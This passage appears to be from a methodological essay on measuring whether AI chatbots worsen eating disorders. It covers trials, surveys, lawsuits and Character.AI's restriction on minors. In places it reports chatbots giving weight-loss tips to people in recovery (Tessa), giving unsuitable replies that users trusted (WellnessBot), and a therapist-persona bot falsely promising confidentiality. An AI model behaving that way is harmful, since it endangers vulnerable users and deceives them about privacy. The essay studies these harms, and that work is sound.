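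Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of the chatbot group uses the chatbot and 20% of the comparison group secretly does too. If using it raises symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, the two groups will differ by only (0.9 − 0.2) × 0.15 = 0.105 standard deviations. Dividing this difference by 0.7 recovers the 0.15, which is called the complier-average causal effect. The guidelines suggest reporting it as a check on the simple difference between groups. It is correct only if assignment affects people solely by changing whether they use a chatbot. That assumption would fail if being told to stop made someone feel deprived.

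Chatbot logs are sensitive. Recording the minutes of use per day is often enough to measure compliance, and participants should be able to agree to that without sharing their conversations.

The chatbot may also change during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models from OpenAI and Anthropic as they came out in August 2025, so the help available changed between the first weeks and the last. Researchers who run their own chatbot can fix the model version, as the guidelines advise, but this isn't possible when studying people's everyday use of a commercial product. If an update reaches both groups on the same day, a comparison of safeguards or memory is still fair, but the result is an average over two versions of the product. Researchers should record the date of the update and check whether the effect differed before and after it.

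### From momentary mood to diagnosis

A trial has to measure outcomes that can change while it runs, because a bad conversation can lower someone's mood in minutes, while an eating disorder may take months to develop. After a 15-minute exposure, researchers can ask participants to rate their mood and body satisfaction on a sliding scale. Over several weeks, they can send short questions to participants' phones, as Schönhals and colleagues did.

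For a trial of a month or more, a validated symptom questionnaire is better. Two options are the Weight Concerns Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, and the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, which covers the past 28 days and so can't measure the effect of a single evening. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* notes that the Weight Concerns Scale has no established threshold for a change that matters to patients. Researchers should therefore choose one before they see any data.

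The most convincing outcome is a new diagnosis, made by an interviewer who doesn't know which group the person was in. New cases are uncommon, so measuring this outcome requires very large groups and long follow-up. If 5% of one group and 7% of the other became ill (invented figures), a trial would need about 2,210 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers should name one main outcome in advance, because testing 12 independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold gives a 46% chance of at least one false positive when there are no real effects. Other measures are still worth collecting, especially how much community content each group reads and whether anyone seeks treatment, because they help show who is replacing community content with chatbot replies and who is moving towards help.

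Under the guidelines, researchers should also ask both groups the same questions about harm and treat unequal dropout as a possible sign of harm. If 30 people leave the memory group and 12 leave the other, the results may be missing the people who got worse.

### Screening, monitoring and stopping

For a trial of mild exposure, screening should exclude anyone under 18, anyone with a current or past eating disorder, and anyone with high scores for weight concern, disordered eating or risk of self-harm. Body size is not a substitute for these criteria. A questionnaire will miss people who hide their symptoms or don't recognise them, so a short interview with a clinician is a sensible second step. The clinician should also be available to people who are screened out, because some of them will have just learned that they may be ill.

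In a trial with existing users, researchers need to screen for people who require urgent care and get it to them before the trial starts. They should not exclude everyone with symptoms, because that would remove the people most important to study.

Monitoring should cover both groups throughout. In the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, trained staff checked every reply after it was sent. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, according to the Mental Elf. Specialists built Therabot for therapy, so a general chatbot would probably need more corrections. With this method, participants also read inappropriate replies before staff can correct them.

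Stopping rules can apply to one participant or to the whole trial. A rule for participants might end the exposure and have a clinician call the same day if someone's score on the Weight Concerns Scale rises by 15 points (an invented threshold) or they show any sign of medical danger. An independent committee should also compare the groups at planned intervals and have the power to halt the trial. The guidelines call for numerical thresholds that trigger a review, a pause or a halt, but their examples mostly concern data quality, such as duplicate entries and careless answers. An eating disorder trial needs clinical thresholds as well.

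Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of stopping it when there is no real effect. With four evenly spaced checks at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. That may be acceptable in a trial of possible harm, but the final analysis has to allow for it. Trials that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, because they stop when the difference happens to be large.

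At the end, researchers should tell participants what the trial was about, which replies were designed to draw attention to appearance, and why those replies were misleading. They should also tell anyone who received falsely tailored content about that deception; the guidelines require ethics board approval and a debriefing in such cases. People in the comparison arm of a safeguard trial should get the safeguards once it ends. Since Jett and colleagues found changes three weeks after their study, follow-ups at one day and one week are too early to be enough. A month is a reasonable minimum for mild exposure, and trials with existing users should continue for longer.

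### Could a repair exercise undo the harm?

Some researchers might want to end an exposure trial with an exercise that reverses its effects. The obvious candidates come from dissonance programmes, in which people argue against the thin ideal and then tend to shift their own attitudes to match.

The full programmes have unusually good evidence. The best known, the Body Project, consists of four one-hour group sessions with discussion, role play and exercises to do at home (*Prevention and early intervention in eating disorders*). *Evaluating whether a peer-led dissonance-based eating disorder prevention program prevents onset* (D’Adamo, Ghaderi and colleagues, 2023) pooled three randomised trials with 1,092 young women at high risk, whom interviewers followed for two to four years. *Recent Innovations in Eating Disorder Prevention and Early Intervention* cites a meta-analysis in which the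 programme cut new eating disorders by 54–77% compared with alternatives. The review also gives an odds ratio of 0.47 for bulimia, or roughly half the odds of developing it, and 0.56 for anorexia, which was not statistically significant.

The trials show that several hours of group work can prevent illness in people at risk, but none of this evidence tests whether a ten-minute exercise given straight after a harmful conversation reverses an effect that researchers have just caused. The programme also works online, with effects of 0.56 to 0.94 on risk factors after a month, but the comparison was with a waiting list and participants did the full programme.

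A brief exercise after the exposure is probably harmless and may help, so offering one is reasonable. An ethics committee should not approve a stronger exposure because the exercise is offered. If every participant does the exercise, a measurement a week later captures only the effect that remains after it, and the study can't show how long the effect would have lasted otherwise. Researchers have to accept this limitation, because the alternative is to withhold help in order to measure how long the harm lasts.

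### How many people a trial needs

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their laboratory pilot that studies of this kind should describe how AI changes people's behaviour rather than pursue statistical power. Such description is valuable. A researcher reading conversation logs might learn that someone skipped a doctor's appointment because a chatbot had reassured her, but could not detect an average change of 0.15 standard deviations, because people's symptoms rise and fall by far more than that for other reasons.

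For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here d is the effect size the trial should be able to detect, z₁ depends on the threshold for statistical significance (1.96 for 5%, and 2.81 for 0.5%), and z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real (0.84 for 80%). For d = 0.41 and the 5% threshold, n is 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.41², or about 94.

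| Effect size d | Where the figure comes from | People per group, 5% threshold | People per group, 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | Pro-eating-disorder websites and body dissatisfaction | 94 | 159 |
| 0.35 | Middle of the range the guidelines suggest for planning | 129 | 218 |
| 0.15 | Tailored health messages | 698 | 1,184 |

The effect size of 0.41 is a poor guide for a study of added harm. It comes from website studies, many of which used harmless material as the comparison. Here both groups have community content, so the difference between them is likely to be smaller. The effect of tailoring may be smaller too. A trial with 94 people in each group would have less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15.

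The guidelines recommend the 0.5% threshold for new claims about AI, because early studies in a field can set a bad precedent if they are wrong. They allow a looser threshold for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A trial large enough to detect an effect of 0.15 at the strict threshold would therefore qualify for the looser one. The guidelines also advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate exists. That would be a mistake here, because a trial with 218 people per group has about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 at the strict threshold.

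In research on harm, a strict threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it easier to miss a real danger. A company deciding whether to switch off a feature might reasonably act on weaker evidence than a scientist would want before announcing a discovery.

If a fifth of participants are expected to drop out, the trial must recruit 873 people per group instead of 698. If secret use shrinks the difference from 0.15 to 0.105, as in the earlier example, the trial needs about 1,424 people per group. According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect is stronger in one subgroup than another takes around four times as many people as testing the main effect.

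Researchers can reduce the required sample size by measuring symptoms before the trial and adjusting for them in the analysis. If the scores before and after correlate at 0.7, this adjustment removes about half of the variation between people, and the sample size falls from 698 to about 356.

### Why a null result does not show safety

Suppose a trial with 50 people in each group finds that memory raises symptoms by 0.05 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. This result would not justify a company's claim that memory is safe, because the 95% confidence interval, from −0.34 to 0.44, includes both a substantial benefit and a harm as large as the pooled estimate for pro-eating-disorder websites. The biology trial had the same problem. Of the people with language models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the interval for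 the ratio of the two ran from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates and write that their trial was underpowered.

To support a claim of safety, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter. Then they run two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between these two limits.

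With a margin of 0.15, the small trial fails the equivalence test because its 90% interval, from −0.28 to 0.38, extends beyond the margin in both directions. A trial with 800 people per group and the same estimate of 0.05 would pass, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.13. If memory had no effect, researchers would need about 762 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. Researchers who only want to rule out harm can drop one of the two tests and would need about 550 per group.

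The equivalence margin is a judgement about how much added harm is acceptable, and a company has an interest in making it wide. People outside the company, including some who have had an eating disorder, should have a say in setting it. Even a narrow margin limits only the average harm across participants, and a finding of equivalence in screened, low-risk adults would be no evidence about people who are already ill.

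### What the Therabot trial found

The best-known trial of a generative chatbot that measured eating disorder symptoms found a benefit. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

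Among participants at risk of an eating disorder, weight concerns improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. The effect size was 0.82 after four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 1.37) and 0.63 after eight (0.07 to 1.18). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported a 19% reduction in concerns about weight and body image. The effect sizes are more informative than this percentage because they account for improvement on the waiting list.

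The intervals are wide, and the later one nearly includes zero. Linardon (2026), in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, points out that these participants were at risk but did not have an established eating disorder. He calls for independent replication and active comparison groups. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so part of the benefit may have come from attention and hope. A comparison with a chatbot that talks about something else would help show how much.

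The Therabot trial is evidence that a chatbot can reduce harm, but not that the general chatbots most people use do so. Specialists trained Therabot on therapy conversations, and staff checked its replies. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, said no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

### Tessa and the version that nobody had tested

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a larger trial of Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. The groups had 352 and 348 women respectively, according to MDedge. The programme consisted of eight ten-minute conversations. After three and six months, concerns about weight and body image had fallen further among women with the chatbot than among those on the waiting list,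 according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Chatbots show potential prevent eating disorders*.

Women in the trial talked to the version of Tessa with prewritten replies. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added generated replies in 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her, and it soon gave her weight-loss tips. The association took Tessa down less than 24 hours after she sent screenshots. The association says Cass never told it about the change, but Cass's chief executive says the change was part of their contract.

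In their 2023 editorial, Sharp and colleagues concluded that the trial results did not apply to the altered chatbot, because the trial had tested a different chatbot. They added that results may not carry over between two versions of a generative chatbot either. They also doubt that the original was purely rule-based. When a user once wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, it told her to keep recognising her great qualities.

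Some of the trouble may have come from the script. In October 2022 the head of another eating disorder charity complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass said this was prewritten text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the original team, denied that her team had written it. Without a saved record of each version, outsiders can't tell who is right.

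The comparison arm didn't match real use either. The trial compared Tessa with a waiting list, but the association was closing its telephone helpline when it began to promote the chatbot. The association later said the two decisions were separate. For people who would otherwise have called the helpline, the relevant comparison was between Tessa and a trained volunteer, which the trial didn't test.

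An organisation that offers a chatbot because of a trial's results should have a contract that forbids changes to the chatbot without notice. Repeating an audit may be enough after a small update, but switching from prewritten to generated replies creates a new product, which needs its own trial.

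## Studying chatbot use in everyday life

In a trial, researchers screen participants and step in when someone deteriorates, so they learn little about how a chatbot affects people who use it unsupervised. Studies of everyday use can include people too ill for a trial and follow them for longer. But participants in these studies choose how much to use a chatbot, and that choice probably depends partly on how ill they are.

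### How many people ask chatbots for help

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The same team had found 13.1% a year earlier, using a slightly differently worded question. About two in five of these users asked for such advice at least once a month. Of the users, 63.3% had told no one, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

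The survey had no questions about diagnoses or eating, so it can't show how many of these users had an eating disorder. It may also have missed many conversations about food, since someone who asks a chatbot for a diet plan might not think of that as mental health advice.

Asking parents instead would miss more. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts on parents' and teenagers' Reddit forums and found that both groups mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about equally often. But parents mentioned companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character, about half as often as teenagers did.

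There is less information about people with eating disorders. *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Sharp, 2025) discusses a survey of clinicians and people with symptoms about AI in eating disorder care. Respondents saw benefits and worried about privacy and accuracy, but their opinions about AI in care don't show what people ask chatbots in everyday life.

In *Private Yet Social*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded the conversations of 26 women with eating disorders, half of them formally diagnosed, who used WellnessBot for ten days. The team had built this chatbot on GPT-4 to support recovery. It tailored its replies heavily, using each woman's profile, recovery goals, warning signs and earlier conversations. The women sent 1,477 messages. In interviews, they said they valued being able to talk about the illness in private and still get an answer.

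The logs also contained replies that were unsuitable for someone with an eating disorder, and none of the women had questioned them. Many trusted the chatbot because they misunderstood how it worked. A researcher who only interviewed users would therefore have missed these replies.

The study is early evidence that such replies occur and go unnoticed, even in a chatbot designed for recovery. It had no comparison group and no untailored version, so it can't show whether the replies made anyone worse. The women also came from support communities, and the team had asked them to remove unsafe goals, such as losing weight, before entering their goals into the chatbot, which wouldn't happen with an ordinary chatbot.

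### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

Clinicians have begun to describe patients whose chatbots encouraged their illness. Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (2026) reports psychologists' warnings that children are using chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach". DB Recovery Resources' *AI can reinforce eating disorders* reports that clinicians at Castle Craig, a treatment centre, see a growing number of women in whom AI tools have reinforced disordered behaviour, but neither source gives a figure.

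A case report that includes the chat log can prove that a chatbot gave a particular reply to a particular person. It can also alert doctors to a kind of harm they had not considered. If a chatbot assured Nora she was healthy, and minutes later she cancelled a medical appointment and told the chatbot that its reply was the reason, the log would be good evidence that the reply influenced her.

A growing number of cases is much weaker evidence. Between the two surveys by McBain's team, the share of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose by almost half. A clinic would then expect the number of its patients who had done so to rise by almost half too, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's eating.

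To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many people used the chatbot and how many of them were harmed. Lawyers and campaigners know neither number. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reports that Tech Justice Law had heard from hundreds of people and families about chatbot harms, and that a law firm had about 50 clients with claims concerning ChatGPT. These counts cover many kinds of harm. Most people who are harmed probably never contact a lawyer, so dividing the counts by millions of users would give a tiny rate that is probably too low.

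Lawsuits also leave open whether chatbots add harm beyond that of community content. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, settled several suits in 2026 that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. A settlement does not decide what caused the harm. Even a full trial would ask whether the product contributed to one person's injury, rather than whether she would have been just as ill with only a forum. Lawyers choose cases with severe harm and good records, so their clients are not typical users. Still, lawsuits can reveal chat logs and company documents that researchers would not otherwise see.

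Different warnings can also rely on the same evidence. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) relies partly on Choi and colleagues' study of 26 participants, so counting the two separately would count the same finding twice.

Clinics could make their reports more useful by asking every new patient the same questions about chatbots, forums and video feeds, including which they used first, and by publishing how many had not used each one. The reports would then show what share of patients had used each, but would still leave out people who never come to a clinic.

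### When illness leads people to both

People with worse symptoms may seek out both chatbots and community content, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. In an invented example, 1,000 people have severe symptoms, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and 1,000 have mild symptoms, averaging 2. Chatbots have no effect on anyone, but 40% of the severe group use them, compared with 10% of the mild group.

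| | Severe symptoms | Mild symptoms | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 400 | 100 | (400 × 4.5 + 100 × 2) ÷ 500 = 4.0 |
| Non-users | 600 | 900 | (600 × 4.5 + 900 × 2) ÷ 1,500 = 3.0 |

The users score a full point higher than the non-users, entirely because of who chose to use a chatbot.

Real data show signs of this pattern. McBain and colleagues found that 27.7% of young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall. Seeing a doctor is only a rough sign of being unwell, because it also reflects willingness to seek help, but either trait could confound a comparison.

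The correlational studies in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* have this difficulty. The review describes the body of research on eating disorders as relatively small. One study found lower body satisfaction among young Mexicans who used generative AI more. Another, of 600 students in Pakistan, linked exposure to AI-generated content with lower self-esteem and body satisfaction.

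Researchers should adjust for what people read before they first used a chatbot. Adjusting for later forum use can introduce a new error, because the chatbot may have changed how much people use the forum. If Nora's chatbot draws her away from the forum, comparing her with a non-user who reads it equally little would remove that effect from the result. Few people could accurately remember what they read before using a chatbot, but a browsing history might show it.

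### Phone questionnaires linked to donated logs

Researchers can get that history by asking participants to answer a few questions on their phones every day for a couple of months and to donate copies of their chatbot conversations and browsing records. Schönhals and colleagues' phone study of social media content relied on women's reports of what they had just seen. Logs add the exact time and text, so researchers can check whether someone's mood fell before or after a conversation.

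Researchers can also grade the chatbot's replies by risk. If symptoms rose after high-risk replies but not after equally long conversations about homework, that would be better evidence of harm than a correlation with hours of use.

The analysis assumes that people who started with similar symptoms and reading habits would have fared equally well if they had received the same replies. This is doubtful because chatbots respond to what people ask. Someone whose illness is getting worse will probably ask riskier questions and get riskier answers, so the replies could be a result of the decline rather than its cause. Researchers can instead compare people who asked nearly the same question and got different answers, though this leaves fewer people to compare.

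The study may also change the behavior it measures. WellnessBot sent a message at 9 pm to any woman who had not already started chatting, and Choi and colleagues saw a spike in use at that hour. A nightly question about body image could also prompt someone to use a chatbot or a forum. Researchers can randomly vary when they send the questions and check whether the times of use shift to match. They should also ask for conversations from before the person heard of the study, which the study can't have influenced.

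A few heavy users can dominate the results. The women in Choi's study exchanged six pairs of messages a day on average, but the median was three and the maximum was 104. If the heaviest users refuse to donate their logs, or skip the questionnaire on their worst days, a study could miss most of the harm.

### Measuring substitution directly

Logs can show whether people use a chatbot in place of community content, which symptom questionnaires cannot. The simplest method is to compare the time people spent on community content before and after they started using a chatbot, with people who did not start as a comparison group. The figures here are invented, and the chatbot minutes include only conversations about food, weight or the body.

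| Average minutes per week | Four weeks before | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| New chatbot users: community content | 300 | 120 |
| New chatbot users: chatbot | 0 | 240 |
| Non-users: community content | 300 | 270 |

The new users' time on community content fell by 180 minutes. It fell by 30 among non-users, perhaps because exams were approaching, so the chatbot accounts for about 150 of the 180. Then

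share of chatbot time taken from community content = 150 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.63

The other 90 chatbot minutes came from elsewhere, such as sleep or television.

Doing the same calculation for each person helps sort people into the groups in the formula for added harm. A share near 1 suggests that someone is replacing community content with the chatbot, and a share near 0 suggests that she is adding the chatbot to what she already reads. Someone with no community content in her earlier logs may be seeing such material for the first time, though she might have found it later anyway. Researchers should publish the spread as well as the average, because an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone replaced half of their community content or that half the people replaced all of it.

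The 150 minutes are an estimate, because people do not start using a chatbot at random. Nora might start because her forum closed or because she quarrelled with its members, and then her forum reading would have fallen even without the chatbot. Researchers should check whether a person's forum reading began to fall before their first conversation with the chatbot.

The records also have to cover every device, because a member who moves from her laptop to her phone can look as though she has stopped using the forum. For a video feed, researchers would need the viewing history as well as the minutes spent in the app, since most of the videos may be unrelated to eating disorders.

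### The same person on different days

Researchers can use the same questionnaires and logs to compare each person's days with and without chatbot use. As in the phone study, lasting traits such as a diagnosis can't explain the difference. But the comparison assumes that nothing else that affects the person's symptoms differs between the two sets of days.

That will often be false, because a bad day may be the reason she opens the chatbot. Suppose Nora rates her body dissatisfaction from 0 to 100 every morning and evening and talks to the chatbot only in the afternoon. Her average ratings here are made up for illustration.

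| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the chatbot | 60 | 64 |
| Days without it | 53 | 55 |

On days when Nora uses the chatbot, she is 9 points more dissatisfied in the evening than on other days. But she is already 7 points more dissatisfied in the morning, before using it, so the gap grows by 2 points during the day. An argument at lunch could explain that increase. The chatbot's real effect could also be larger than 2 points, because people who wake up feeling unusually bad tend to recover somewhat during the day, and Nora didn't.

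Service outages would provide a fairer comparison. Nora's mood doesn't cause outages, so researchers could compare her ratings on days when the chatbot was down with her ratings on similar days when it worked. Outages are usually short, though, and she could spend the time on another chatbot or on her forum.

Effects that last overnight cause a different error. If Tuesday's conversation still upsets her on Wednesday, when she doesn't use the chatbot, the measured difference between days with and without it shrinks. As in the phone study, harm that accumulates over months may not appear.

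### Randomly encouraging people to use a safeguard

In an encouragement design, researchers randomise who is invited to do something. For example, a chatbot company that already offers an optional filter for high-risk replies about food and weight could send a message recommending it to a randomly chosen half of its adult users. Everyone would still be free to choose whether to use the filter, unlike in a trial that assigns chatbot versions. The researchers would need to know who got the message, who switched the filter on, and how symptoms changed in both halves.

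They then compare everyone who got the message with everyone who didn't, by intention to treat. Suppose 40% of the invited users switch it on, compared with 10% of the others, and average symptoms end up 0.045 standard deviations lower in the invited half. The same correction as for secret chatbot use in a trial gives 0.045 ÷ 0.30 = 0.15 standard deviations for the people whom the message persuaded. (All these figures are invented.)

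The correction fails if the message affects symptoms in some other way. A message about eating might prompt someone to see a doctor, or make her feel watched and lead her to switch to an app with weaker safeguards. Sending the other half a similar message about an unrelated setting would help with the second problem but not the first. The company could also word the message more neutrally, though fewer people would respond.

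Paying people to respond would bring in more responses but create new problems. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, discuss earlier experiments that paid randomly chosen people to use social media less. The participants knew what they were being paid for, which may have influenced their answers, and the money may have made them happier. In one experiment, the main sample included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to deactivate it for a month.

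If the study fails, the most likely reason is that too few people responded. If everyone followed their assignment and the difference between groups were 0.15 standard deviations, the study would need 698 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For a difference of 0.045, it would need about 7,750 per group. A large company could reach that many users with one notification, but an independent team probably couldn't. The people who respond may also be those least attached to their illness. In that case, a good result would show that the safeguard helps people who want protection, but not whether it would help in Nora's case.

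### When access changes for one group only

When a company or government restricts a chatbot for one group but not another, researchers can compare how each group's symptoms change. This method is called difference-in-differences. The figures in this invented example are average symptoms, in standard deviations above the average for a healthy reference group.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
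| Restricted group | 0.60 | 0.52 | −0.08 |
| Unrestricted group | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |

effect of the restriction = −0.08 − (−0.03) = −0.05

The restricted group was more ill to begin with, but that alone doesn't bias the estimate. The method assumes that without the restriction both groups would have changed by the same amount, here −0.03. Researchers can't test this parallel trends assumption directly, but they can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

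A small average effect can imply a much larger effect on the people who used the chatbot. Suppose the estimated effect of restricting the chatbot is −0.05 standard deviations, but only 10% of the restricted group had ever used it. If the restriction did nothing for the other 90%, the average effect on users would have to be −0.05 ÷ 0.10 = −0.50 standard deviations. That is larger in magnitude than the pooled estimate of 0.41 for the effect of pro-eating-disorder websites on body dissatisfaction, and it would have to come from losing access to a single service, even though some users would have found another. Before believing the estimate, researchers should check whether something else happened to the restricted group at the same time, or whether that group was already improving faster than the comparison group.

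Braghieri and colleagues applied this method to the early spread of Facebook, which opened to US colleges in stages between February 2004 and September 2006. They combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of students' health. They then compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change at colleges whose access stayed the same.

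Facebook's arrival worsened an overall index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). The effect was mainly on depression and anxiety, and the estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero.

That is weak reassurance about eating disorders. The survey asked students whether they had had anorexia or bulimia in the past year, so it would have missed most disordered eating, and students often hide these illnesses. Facebook was also a different product then. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a commentary on the study, points out that the site lacked a content feed and general photo sharing, features through which much thinspiration now reaches people.

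The study's checks are a better model than its result. Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and students there already had worse mental health, so the team checked the semesters before Facebook arrived at each college and found no sign that the groups were already diverging. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends.

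Braghieri and colleagues had no data on who used Facebook, but knew that about 85% of students had an account. If the whole effect fell on those students, it would be 0.085 ÷ 0.85 = 0.10 standard deviations each, which is plausible. If it fell only on the 15% without an account, it would be about 0.57 each, which the researchers call implausibly large. The invented restriction would also require an implausibly large effect.

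### Character.AI's restriction on under-18s

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and for less as the deadline approached. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the final phase-out began on 24 November in the United States, with other countries to follow. Australia's eSafety Commissioner also gives 25 November as the date from which under-18s could no longer chat.

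Adults kept access to Character.AI's chats. Under-18s lost it but could still reread old chats and make characters, videos and stories, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Researchers could therefore compare users aged 16 and 17 with users aged 18 and 19, measuring both groups first no later than 28 October and again once the phase-out was complete.

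Researchers would need to find people who had used the service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the restriction affected the roughly 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users who were minors, but the calculation requires the proportion of all minors who used the service. Dupré reports that US state attorneys general count 2.1 million minors' accounts. Based on the population figures in the survey by McBain and colleagues, there was roughly one account for every 12 Americans aged 12 to 17. Some teenagers had several accounts and others had registered as adults, so the true share could be higher or lower.

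So few teenagers used the service that a general survey of them would be nearly useless. If 10% had used it and losing it changed each user's symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, the average change across all teenagers would be 0.015 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 140,000 people in each age group in each of the two surveys, if different people answered each time. Surveying only people who had used the service would reduce this to about 1,400. The survey by McBain and colleagues can't serve as either survey, because it took place once, in the month of the phase-out, and didn't ask about eating.

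The "before" period was also unusual. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told The Verge that earlier restrictions in 2025 had already led some under-18s to leave for other platforms. Those who remained in October may have been the most attached to Character.AI.

Many under-18s probably stayed on Character.AI after November too. According to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, Character.AI doesn't verify ages, and users can easily enter a false one. The company introduced software to estimate ages, but Anand acknowledged that someone could always get round the checks. In *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of social media age limits, children described making new accounts with false birthdays. If a third of under-18s kept chatting by posing as adults, the measured effect would shrink by a third. Those teenagers might also end up in the adult comparison group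 if researchers relied on registered ages.

Others moved to different chatbots. The developer of OpenCharacter, a smaller service, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that users arrived from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". He let people connect models without safeguards, so the restriction may have moved some teenagers from a moderated chatbot to an unmoderated one. The study would then measure the effect of closing one service, and a null result would not show that chatbots do no harm.

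When it restricted chat, Character.AI also offered teenagers interactive stories in its place and gave them lists of other teen forums and mental health resources, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. A later improvement could therefore come from the resources, or a decline from the forums, rather than from the loss of chat. In Australia, limits on social media accounts for under-16s took effect about two weeks later, on 10 December, so researchers there could hardly separate the effects of the two restrictions.

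Finally, researchers cannot assume that taking a chatbot away will have the opposite effect of introducing it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, some users described the age restrictions as the loss of something that had helped them cope. People who lose a chatbot might have worse symptoms for a few weeks even if it had been harming them. Researchers should therefore measure symptoms several times over at least six months and not treat an early rise as proof that the chatbot was good for users.

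Despite these problems, the restriction is worth studying because it affected one age group on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any individual's symptoms. It can therefore give better evidence about cause and effect than an ordinary survey of users. But it can't isolate the effect of tailoring, because the teenagers lost the characters, the conversation and the companionship at the same time.

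### Consent and privacy

Researchers may already be too late to get chat logs from the affected teenagers. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company wrote that the buyer of its platform would receive adults' chat histories but not under-18s' accounts and data. A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. Withholding the teenagers' data is good for their privacy, but it could leave researchers with logs from the comparison group only.

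The case also shows why a promise of confidentiality needs to cover what happens if a company fails. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test by consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay between them. Two smaller developers told the Bureau that they could read their users' private conversations, and one had told users that the conversations were encrypted.

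Participants should know who will hold their logs, for how long, and whether anyone could sell them. They should be able to look through their conversations and remove any they don't want to share. Researchers can count the removed conversations without seeing the contents, which gives some idea of how much is missing.

Researchers often don't need the text of conversations. Software on the participant's own phone could sort each conversation by topic and risk, and send only the category, time and length, which is enough to measure substitution. To check that the software sorts conversations correctly, researchers would need a smaller group to agree to share the full text. Photographs should stay on the phone unless the study is about images. Forum pages contain messages from other members who never agreed to take part, so researchers should keep only each page's address and the time spent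 there.

Studying teenagers is harder because researchers usually need a parent's permission, and a parent who signs a form about chatbots and eating may well start asking questions. Teenagers who hide their chatbot use would then refuse to take part, and they may be the ones at greatest risk. An ethics committee might let older teenagers consent for themselves if the researchers collect little data and have a clinician available.

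Researchers also have to decide how to respond to signs of danger in the logs. In Choi's study, two researchers monitored the conversations every day, ready to step in if the chatbot encouraged self-harm. They left other inappropriate replies uncorrected until the final interviews to see how the women reacted. Leaving such replies uncorrected may be defensible for ten days, but not for three months with someone who is losing weight. If people donate their logs afterwards, an emergency may be long past before anyone reads about it. Participants need to know whether and when researchers will read their conversations, because someone who believes a researcher is watching might describe an emergency to the chatbot and wait for help.

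## Calculating the population effect and reaching a verdict

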